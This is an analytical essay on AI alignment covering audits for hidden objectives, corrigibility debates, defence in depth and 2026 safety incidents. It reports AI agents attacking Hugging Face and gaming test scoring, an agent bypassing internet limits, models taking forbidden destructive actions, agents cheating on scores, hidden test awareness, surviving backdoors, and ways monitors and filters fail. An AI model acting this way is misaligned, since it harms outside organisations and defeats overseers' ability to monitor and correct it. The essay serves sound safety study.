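Steering a model along a direction can also mislead people. Honesty steering lowered success in AuditBench because the steered models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent auditing them followed up on those confessions.

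The lens team also tried to improve a model's behaviour indirectly. They stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on good reflections. Its behaviour then improved on uninterrupted tasks. Removing the newly active directions, for words such as "ethical" and "honest", largely undid the improvement. This is fairly good evidence that the team had changed something affecting behaviour, though they hadn't explained the rest of the network.

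Training can reduce some failures even when nobody looks inside the model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. For each problem, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved results on every test.

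For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The best AI method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers attempted. But the researchers got one try each, while the AI's result was the best of about 150, which makes the comparison less impressive.

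The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covered only the ten chosen problems.

Anthropic's blog presents the same work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it includes the word "well-characterized", and the agents need a test to aim at. Chen and colleagues say this leaves out failures that are new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

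### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. In February 2026, Anthropic used activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and maps of the model's computation in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, a milder version of the blackmail result.

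Evidence from models' internals has since shown that they often suspect a test without mentioning it, so an auditor who counted only what they wrote would underestimate how often this happens. For Claude Mythos Preview, white-box tools found unmentioned suspicion in about 29% of audit transcripts, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of that model's card. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

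In the card for Claude Mythos 5, also from June, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability work that the model was aware at the time that it was breaking the rules. Clearer rules might help a model that misunderstood its instructions, but would probably do less for one that already represents its action as forbidden.

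These findings feed into an overall judgement that also relies on the model's behaviour and capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had assessed as very low. In September, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than because of anything found in the models' internals.

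### Planted flaws and natural ones

Most of these success rates were measured on flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model briefly on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its internal activity. A flaw that developed over the whole of training might be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would also help them find natural ones.

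How a flaw is planted also affects the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds, in models with planted biases, a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model states its bias and how well a black-box audit does. A high success rate might therefore be due to a good tool, or just to test models that often state their biases.

Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones in one respect, because researchers often train the model to deny them. A natural flaw such as flattery may show up openly in ordinary conversation. But if developers repeatedly train a model against a detector, they may teach it to evade the detector without removing the flaw.

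### How much a clean audit should reassure people

Suppose 10% of models like the one being audited have a hidden bad objective. The audit flags 80% of those and mistakenly flags 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the bad objective, and 20 of them pass. Of the other 900 models, 855 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 875 chance of having a bad objective, or about 2.3%.

Now suppose the audit catches only 20% of bad objectives in the models that matter most, perhaps because those models are better at recognising tests. Then 80 bad models pass along with the 855 others, and the chance that a passing model has a bad objective is about 8.6%, only slightly lower than before the audit.

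More generally, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a bad objective by (1 − d)/(1 − f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. The next table uses the same 10% starting point and 5% false alarm rate. For d, its middle rows use the average success rates on the easiest and hardest groups of models in AuditBench.

| Detection rate | Chance of a bad objective after a clean audit | After an alarm |
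|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 51.3% | 5.4% | 53% |
| 22.2% | 8.3% | 33% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |

The middle rows are only a rough guide. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and the agent was allowed ten guesses. The table also shows that an alarm is useful even from a weak audit. At a detection rate of 20%, it triples the chance that something is wrong.

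An average detection rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose an audit detects 80% of the bad objectives that are easy to find and 20% of those that are hard to find, and the two kinds are equally common. After a clean audit, the chance of a bad objective is about 5.5%, and four fifths of that comes from objectives that are hard to find. Repeating the audit would help less than the first time, because the flaws that remain are mostly the ones it is least likely to detect.

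Nobody knows the true detection rate for the models that matter most. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught all three of three saboteurs, but three cases are too few to reliably tell a good audit from a mediocre one. An audit that catches 80% of saboteurs would catch all three about half the time, and one that catches 37% would still do so 5% of the time.

### False assurance

A partial audit could do harm if it leads people to take more risk than the evidence justifies. In the first example above, a clean audit reduces the chance of a bad objective by a factor of about 4.4. If the company then gives the model enough access to do five times as much damage, expected harm is higher than before the audit. If the detection rate is really 20%, giving the model enough access to do 17% more damage cancels the benefit.

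*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar worry about a published assessment. It praises the card for being open about its limits but considers some of the verdicts stronger than the methods warrant. Monitoring a model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down, and the card may underestimate how often the model recognises a test. The evaluators also come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The paper adds that none of this shows Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

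Defenders of auditing can answer that companies will make release decisions even without audits, and that even 8.6% is a better-informed estimate than 10%. Auditing games also let people measure how often an audit fails, which they can't do with a general impression that a model seems fine. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because a benchmark with only one kind of model could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder cases.

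Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably detect current Claude models openly trying to sabotage the company. They don't extend this conclusion to models that sabotage subtly, hide their aims or recognise tests, and they propose experiments on such models next. Their auditor said they would try hard to block a broad release of the saboteurs. The auditor also found warning signs in the two benign models, and in a real audit the team would have investigated these signs further before release.

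## Can mistakes still be corrected once AI is powerful?

If an audit misses a bad objective, people can still retrain the model when the objective shows up in its behavior, as long as the model doesn't prevent it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that people could overcome every difficulty he lists if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears that they won't get the retries.

Suppose a method for aligning a superintelligence has a 20% chance of working. Ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success, even if people learned nothing from the failures. With only one attempt, the chance would be 20%. Partial progress would still help, for example by raising that chance to 30%, but people could no longer make up for a poor method by trying again.

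### Before and after

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where an AI, or a group of AIs, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align AI before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterwards. Nobody can observe beforehand what an AI would do with a real option of taking over, because it doesn't have one yet. Once it does, nobody would survive a bad choice to learn from it.

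They argue that having several superintelligences police one another wouldn't avoid this problem, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time it mattered. If an AI designs its own successors, what people learned from its internals may not apply to those successors.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a story to explain why a good track record wouldn't reassure them. Before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics, aliens offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery and promise to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists then discover Newton's theory and, after many successful predictions, want to launch. One of the few signs of trouble is Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun moves about one degree more every 8,400 years than the theory predicts. A regulator would have to forbid the launch because of that discrepancy.

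Most successful theories have a few unexplained anomalies, so a regulator who followed this rule everywhere would forbid almost everything, even though most of those anomalies turn out to be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real regulator to know which ones matter. They conclude that nobody should attempt the delivery or build a superintelligence.

### Steps that resemble one another

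Barak replies in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that AI has improved continuously so far, so there is little reason to expect a clean division between the time before AI can take over and the time after. A takeover would require several abilities, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, and AIs will probably acquire them at different times.

Barak also objects to the comparison with Bob, the mock dictator of a town, because there would be many generations of Bobs. They would start as interns, then manage teams of other Bobs, and eventually one might become the real mayor of a town and another might run a province. For the plan to fail without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other work. Barak expects to see increasingly large failures along the way. If the outcome is bad, he thinks it will be because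 people had many chances to get it right and failed each time.

One commenter describes a situation in which all these generations would be little help. Call an AI a *schemer* if it hides its aims in order to pursue them later. Suppose every schemer above some level of ability, X, can hide reliably, but AIs can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only the schemers below X, which may be unlike the others because they are bad at hiding. Researchers would see nothing wrong with the AIs between X and Y, even if some were schemers.

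This also requires the schemers to be patient. An AI that expects its developers to replace it might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success, which would warn people. It would wait only if it were content for a later model to take over instead. Barak finds this unlikely, because the model would have to care about nothing except takeover and identify with its successors.

The number of generations matters less than whether something could stop all of them from revealing a flaw. If each of ten flawed generations independently has a 30% chance of revealing the flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. If there is also a 50% chance that every generation is already above level X and reveals nothing, the chance of a warning falls to about 49%, and even a hundred generations would raise it only to 50%.

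Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change his critics' minds. One commenter's answer was a near-zero failure rate on safety problems the models can already handle, with almost no lying in their written reasoning and no accidental deletion of whole codebases. The commenter worries that methods that work well enough now may not later. Another answer was for humans to fully understand the smallest version of GPT-2.

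### Whether a single try requires a sudden jump

In her *Asterisk* review *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier (2025) argues that the book's claim of a single chance depends on an unstated assumption that superintelligence would be so different from current AI that studying current AI teaches people nothing. She says that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people get more than one chance.

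Harms answers in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that present work is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Engineers could use everything they had learned from earlier spacecraft, but failure would still be final because it would kill everyone, whether or not the problem was new.

Collier counts failures with weaker AIs as shots, because people learn from them, while Harms counts only attempts to align an AI that could take over. On Harms's definition, the first attempt is unique even if progress is gradual, but that doesn't tell us how likely it is to fail. A team that had deflected nine smaller asteroids would have one shot at the tenth, but its odds might be very good if the asteroids were similar enough.

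In a later exchange, Clara Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument depends on an intelligence explosion. She still thinks its case for near-certain disaster depends on a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. She would have agreed with a book that argued the chance of disaster is unacceptably high.

Much of the exchange concerns Sable, an AI in the book's fictional scenario. Its developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get around its safety training and escape. Collier sees this as a sudden jump. A critic replies that Sable combines three plausible technical advances, which is normal for a new generation of models, and that AIs had thought about avoiding retraining as early as 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario isn't a prediction. Collier then asks why studying earlier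 models wouldn't help people contain Sable if it only does more of what they did.

The strongest answer in the exchange is that a safeguard can fail suddenly even while abilities grow smoothly. In the book's example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese. A commenter imagines an overseer with no sense of humour reading an AI's thoughts. When the AI becomes slightly more capable and learns sarcasm, the overseer sees familiar words and misses their new meaning. These examples are a good reason to expect some safeguards to fail unnoticed, but people did discover the Portuguese loophole and could then work on fixing it. The book's conclusion requires such a failure to be fatal before anyone discovers it.

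Collier adds that no particular level of intelligence lets an AI take over, because its chances also depend on the world around it. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover scenarios would need many slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks people's decisions while AIs are in that range will matter a great deal.

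This suggests that people could postpone the critical try, or perhaps avoid it. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, ties the critical try to the first time AIs have a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. If superhuman agents worked throughout the economy, it would be easier to deny this advantage to any individual AI, as Carlsmith recommends, than to all AIs together. Barak also accepts that AIs deeply built into the world's infrastructure could cause extinction if they all turned malicious at once. He hopes researchers will be able to measure and monitor that risk by then.

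### Whether AI can help in time

Barak objects that the book treats AI helpers as either too weak to be much use or too dangerous to trust. He expects that as AIs improve, they will strengthen both people's defences and research into controlling AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says people should try extremely hard to use AI labour to get better at handling the alignment problem.

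Faster research doesn't help if AI speeds up everything equally. For example, suppose alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and dangerous AI is six years away. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, alignment takes two years and dangerous AI arrives in 1.2 years, so alignment is still late. AI changes the order only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, or if people use much more of it for safety.

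Some safety work, such as watching how a system behaves over a year, can't go faster. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will fit into one. He puts the chance of much faster growth at 10% to 20%. Even on his main guess, by the end of a year-long observation the system would be out of date by three to five years of progress.

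Another difficulty is that people have to judge the AIs' work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* warns that without a mature science of AI, an organisation can't reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. If one proposal in 100 would work, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, only about 8% of the accepted proposals will work. Having AIs write ten times as many proposals wouldn't change that percentage. Better reviewing would raise it, and AIs might help with that by running experiments that people can check.

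A commenter reverses MacAskill's question about confidence in disaster, asking how anyone can be confident that all this work, including help from AI, will be enough. If a mistake would be irreversible, the people who want to go ahead need a good answer.

### A threshold with room for error

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that alignment has a threshold but people don't need to hit the target exactly. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps people find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He thinks an AI that is close enough to corrigible will help people make it more corrigible.

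He proposes an AI that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer wants the off switch to work, so the AI turns off when they press it. The AI doesn't need an accurate theory of human values to do this. If it considers an action because that action would deceive the overseer, it can easily predict that the overseer would object.

Most goal-directed AIs would prefer successors that share their own goals, so a mistake in those goals would persist. A corrigible AI would prefer successors that share its overseer's goals. Even if it has slightly misunderstood the overseer's goals, it knows that the overseer would want the misunderstanding corrected. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes guide AI systems back after a small misstep.

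We can show how this affects a threshold with a simple model that uses invented numbers. An AI with an error below 10 points accepts correction, so the next generation inherits only half of its error. An AI with an error of 10 points or more resists correction, so the next generation inherits all of it. Each generation also adds some new error.

| Starting error | New error per generation | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
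|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 16.5 |

With 2 points of new error per generation, any starting error below 10 eventually settles at about 4. Reducing the starting error from 9 to 1 therefore has no lasting benefit, but reducing it from 11 to 9 changes the outcome. In the last row, even a perfect start fails because each generation adds more error than correction can remove. The process stays safe only if the new error per generation divided by the fraction corrected is less than 10.

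Large jumps between generations would therefore still be dangerous. Christiano says his argument holds only if AI systems don't leap to a completely different part of the landscape, and that some small changes could also throw them off course. Developers would need to design AIs so that the likely errors aren't of that kind. He also warns that an AI that lets people correct it only because it shares their long-term values could become their adversary if its values were slightly different.

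### Whether an AI would stay correctable

Critics doubt that corrigibility would last as an AI learned and reflected on its goals. One of them imagines an AI that wants to help its supervisor but also comes to care about somebody else. It decides to help the supervisor with everything unless the supervisor tries to hurt that person, which it doesn't expect. It is then no longer corrigible, although nobody trained it to resist. The critic admits that this is a made-up story about a rather human AI, but thinks Christiano's argument also depends on a story of the same kind.

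A space probe that accepts new software by radio has the same weakness. Engineers on the ground can correct almost any mistake in its programming, however odd its software is, unless they accidentally send instructions that make it ignore the radio. Nothing in the probe helps prevent that mistake.

As Christiano describes it, Yudkowsky worries that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then apply the same principle in extreme ways once it is more intelligent. Christiano replies that smarter AIs will be better at predicting what their overseers want. That helps if the problem is misunderstanding, but not if the AI has stopped wanting to obey, because it would then also be better at predicting how to avoid correction.

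A very persuasive AI might also accept every correction and still control which corrections people make. If it could talk anyone into anything, its obedience would offer little protection. Defenders of corrigibility answer that the overseer would object if they knew the AI was trying to change their values, so a corrigible AI wouldn't try. But any way of presenting a complicated choice may influence the decision. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, except in a few simple cases, strong corrigibility requires people to work out human values first, and that this matters more as AIs make more powerful and longer-term decisions.

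Recent formal work makes parts of Christiano's argument more precise. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers for AAAI 2026, an AI conference. The first proves that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable. The second gives guarantees of corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015, including over many steps and when the AI can't observe everything. It also proves an upper limit on the chance of failure when the AI learns and plans imperfectly.

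The summary describes corrigibility as part of a "narrow sliver" of objectives that escape the first paper's main limit. This is compatible with Christiano's broad target, because even if few objectives are worth aiming at, people might be able to miss one of them by a lot and still recover. But a tiny chance of failure on each decision adds up over millions of decisions, so people would still need a way to recover.

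Other researchers have found a way to modify an AI's goal so that it loses nothing by accepting an update. The AI predicts how much reward it would have earned if it could have prevented the update without giving up any reward, and it receives that amount when it accepts. If it expected 60 points under its old goal, it gets 60 either way and has no reason to resist. In two experiments in small grid worlds, agents learned goals of this kind and behaved as intended. These results apply to an AI that already has the right kind of goal, and current training methods can't guarantee that a large network will acquire one.

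### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

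OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 20 September, another agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

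People who expect gradual progress can point out that these failures were visible and far from catastrophic, and that OpenAI responded to them. This is roughly what Barak predicted. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of an error caught in time, because OpenAI found the problem before releasing the model to the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters can point out that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were behind it. The September incident came after OpenAI had tightened its precautions, so the fix was incomplete at best. The pauses were OpenAI's choice, and a less careful competitor could have carried on. OpenAI also fell well short of the near-zero failure rate that Barak's critic asked for.

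Both sides expected incidents like these, so the incidents are only weak evidence for one side over the other. Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were already noticing a steady trickle of warning signs. The agents were also nowhere near able to take over the world, so their behaviour is evidence about AI before the critical point.

The incidents provide evidence about how quickly developers notice failures. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its agents, and Anthropic may have taken months in some cases. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). People could recover from these break-ins despite the delays, but a more capable AI could do much more damage in a week. Barak's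 view would gain support if escapes became rarer and developers noticed them sooner as models became more capable. If each repair worked only until the next model arrived, people would have less reason to trust the repairs they made before the first AI that could take over.

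## Adding up partial safeguards when the threshold is unknown

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped the *sandboxes*, or isolated environments, that OpenAI had built to contain them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since stopped relying on sandboxes alone and uses several layers of protection, an approach engineers call *defence in depth*. If one layer fails, the others may still prevent harm, limit it or alert people in time.

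Layers of safeguards can lower risk by degrees even if safety has a threshold, because each layer is another chance to stop a failure. Extra alignment work can also lower risk by degrees when nobody knows how much is enough, because any addition might be the one that reaches the threshold.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures, and a failure does harm only if it gets past all three. If they miss independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of failures get through. But if half of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three at once, about 5% get through, 50 times as many. Safeguards failing together from a shared cause is called a *common-mode failure*, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness barely reduces it.

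| Number of safeguards | Failures that get through if all misses are independent | If half of the misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

A fourth safeguard that missed 30% of failures would reduce the share that gets through from 5% to 1.5%, if its misses were independent of the others'. That would do more good than adding another safeguard of the same kind as the existing three. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) concludes that researchers should often favour methods with unusual weaknesses over more reliable methods that fail in the same conditions as existing ones.

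These calculations treat failures as random, but a capable AI, or a person trying to misuse one, can look for a method that gets past every layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that defence in depth may be necessary because individual safeguards are unreliable. Its example combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and a monitor for harmful content. The report also says that users can sometimes get harmful answers by splitting a request into smaller steps. If each step looks innocent, the model, the filters and the monitor might all let it through.

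An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that developers were adopting defence in depth, and said that combining safeguards from different stages strengthens protection. Combining them probably does help, but nobody can say how much. Bengio and colleagues find that attacks on safeguards still succeed fairly often, though less often than before, and that there is little evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

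OpenAI's safeguards could share a weakness. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists three: monitoring, alignment and security measures. Part of the monitoring relies on a model's written reasoning. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to write harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead, so a mistake in alignment training could also make this monitoring fail. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The models doing this work may then share a hidden flaw with the models they defend against.

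OpenAI has partly guarded against this. Its monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the model writes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for whatever is monitored. Teams of its strongest models also try to break out of the sandboxes, which could reveal a shared weakness before a real failure does.

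### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak expects safety to come from defence in depth rather than one brilliant idea. Dung and Mai examined whether today's alignment methods differ enough for this to work. They judged whether each of seven methods would fail under each of seven conditions, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, deception that emerges early in training, or collusion between AIs.

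Three of the methods fit easily into how companies already train models. One uses human ratings, another replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and the third, *weak-to-strong generalisation*, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In *debate*, two AIs argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* changes directions in a model's internal activity, as in the honesty experiments described earlier. The next table shows, for each combination of methods, how many conditions clearly defeat all of them according to Dung and Mai's ratings.

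| Combination | Shared failure conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Human ratings, AI ratings and weak-to-strong generalisation | 5 |
| Human ratings and debate | 4 |
| Human ratings and representation engineering | 2 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 |

Debate and representation engineering would both fail in one case, when a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves dangerously in new situations. By Dung and Mai's ratings, six of the seven methods would fail in this case. The exception is *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai think it would be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use it. Publicly funded projects might be better placed to accept the lower capability.

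Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the counts are only a rough guide because one very likely shared condition could matter more than five less likely ones. Some ratings are also doubtful. In their table, they rate *iterated amplification*, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. No one has shown that debate works in a highly capable general system, let alone alongside representation engineering.

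Some experimental evidence suggests that methods can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who gave a model a *backdoor*, so that it misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training on human ratings, training on examples of good answers, and training against attacks could all fail to remove it, even in combination. Because the researchers planted this flaw, the result shows that such a common-mode failure is possible but not how often one would arise naturally.

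### What safety engineers think is missing

OpenAI now writes *safety cases* for its models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, so it concerns relative rather than absolute safety. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that AI alignment researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method.

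Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI mostly rest on the developer having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers run tests too, but to call an aircraft safe, they also rely on decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. For AI, these could include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

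Layers of evidence can also have a common-mode failure. If every part of a safety case depends on tests just before release, a model that recognises tests could defeat the whole argument. Evidence from the training data, the design and later use would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. They want developers to record every hazard, what they did about it and who accepted the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that one training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the effort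 and expense of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This gives developers a reason to keep making partial improvements even after they have met a minimum standard.

But it's unclear how much of this will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods will probably struggle with neural networks, and their example has "X%" wherever a measurement should go. OpenAI has adopted part of their advice. Its models must now pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders.

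### When nobody knows how much work is enough

The second argument for partial progress applies even if there is only one safeguard and it is useless until it's complete. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled problems like this in 2014. Each problem has a difficulty, D. People solve it completely once they have put in D units of effort, and not at all before then. If they don't know D, their chance of success after x units is the probability that D is no greater than x. That chance usually rises smoothly as x increases, even though the problem has a threshold.

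In the simplest case, D is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Each unit of effort then adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so expected safety is proportional to effort, even though an unfinished solution provides no safety.

For many research problems, people don't even know roughly how large D is. Cotton-Barratt has in mind cases where no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100, has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. He suggests spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of D, so that each doubling is equally likely to contain the answer. If a and b are the lowest and highest plausible difficulties, the chance of success after x units is:

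log(x/a) / log(b/a)

With a range from 1 to 10,000, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 points, but each additional unit of effort adds less than the one before.

| Effort so far | Chance of success | Gain from ten more units | Gain from doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 50% | 1 point | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.1 points | 7.5 points |

Extra work is therefore most valuable in a field where people have done little so far. A follow-up paper, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014), uses the same model to estimate the benefit of each dollar spent on research.

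These chances also change as people learn more. If they have spent 100 units without success, they can rule out every difficulty below 100, and doubling their effort then has a 15% chance of solving the problem. This assumes they would recognise success, but with alignment they might not, since audits can miss a bad objective. The model gives them a good reason to do more work, but they can't use it to judge when they have done enough to build something dangerous.

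The curve can also have flat parts. If a solution needs at least 1,000 units of routine work, there is no chance of success before then. Solving most of the smaller questions in a problem may help very little if one of them contains nearly all the difficulty. More effort on a hopeless approach would also add nothing. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Nicholas Wu points out that failure could mean either that the problem is hard or that the approach is bad. In his model, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to old ones.

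### From steam engines to the impossible

Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. (P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether a computer that can quickly check the answer to a problem can always find the answer quickly too.) *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* develops this into a more detailed scale. On this view, research covers harder and harder scenarios, and each one it covers makes a good outcome more likely.

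*How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum post from 2026, puts rough numbers on Olah's scale. It estimates that making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work, and that rocketry up to the end of Apollo took about 3.5 million. For AI safety so far, it estimates 3,600 to 27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000. The post also offers a guess that alignment is 10% to 20% done. At the middle value, this implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, which is more than the estimate for steam engine safety and much less than the one for rocketry.

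In Cotton-Barratt's model, these figures imply that doubling all the work done so far would have about a 12% chance of being enough, if the total needed is between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If there is also a 50% chance that the problem is harder than Apollo or impossible, the chance of success falls to 6%. The inputs are weak because AI models produced most of the post's estimates, and some of their ranges for the amount of safety work didn't overlap.

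A single scale of effort also doesn't work for the hardest problems. The post estimates that mathematicians have spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP, far less than engineers spent on Apollo. Mathematicians seem to need a new idea more than additional people. If alignment is like this, much of the present work may not bring a solution closer. The post suggests this is unlikely and that AI safety will probably resemble air safety, where engineers add many layers of precautions and patch the gaps.

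### Measuring progress in log-odds

By 2022, Yudkowsky thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He proposed measuring progress by the *log-odds* of survival. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and doubling the odds counts as one *bit* of progress, whatever the starting odds.

| Chance of survival | After one bit of progress | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
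| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

This is the S-curve from the first section. If the chance starts at 0.1%, five bits of progress would raise it only to about 3%, but ten would raise it to 51%. A project that seems to change almost nothing could therefore matter a lot if enough other projects also succeed. Yudkowsky didn't expect enough of them to succeed, but he still wanted people to make whatever progress they could.

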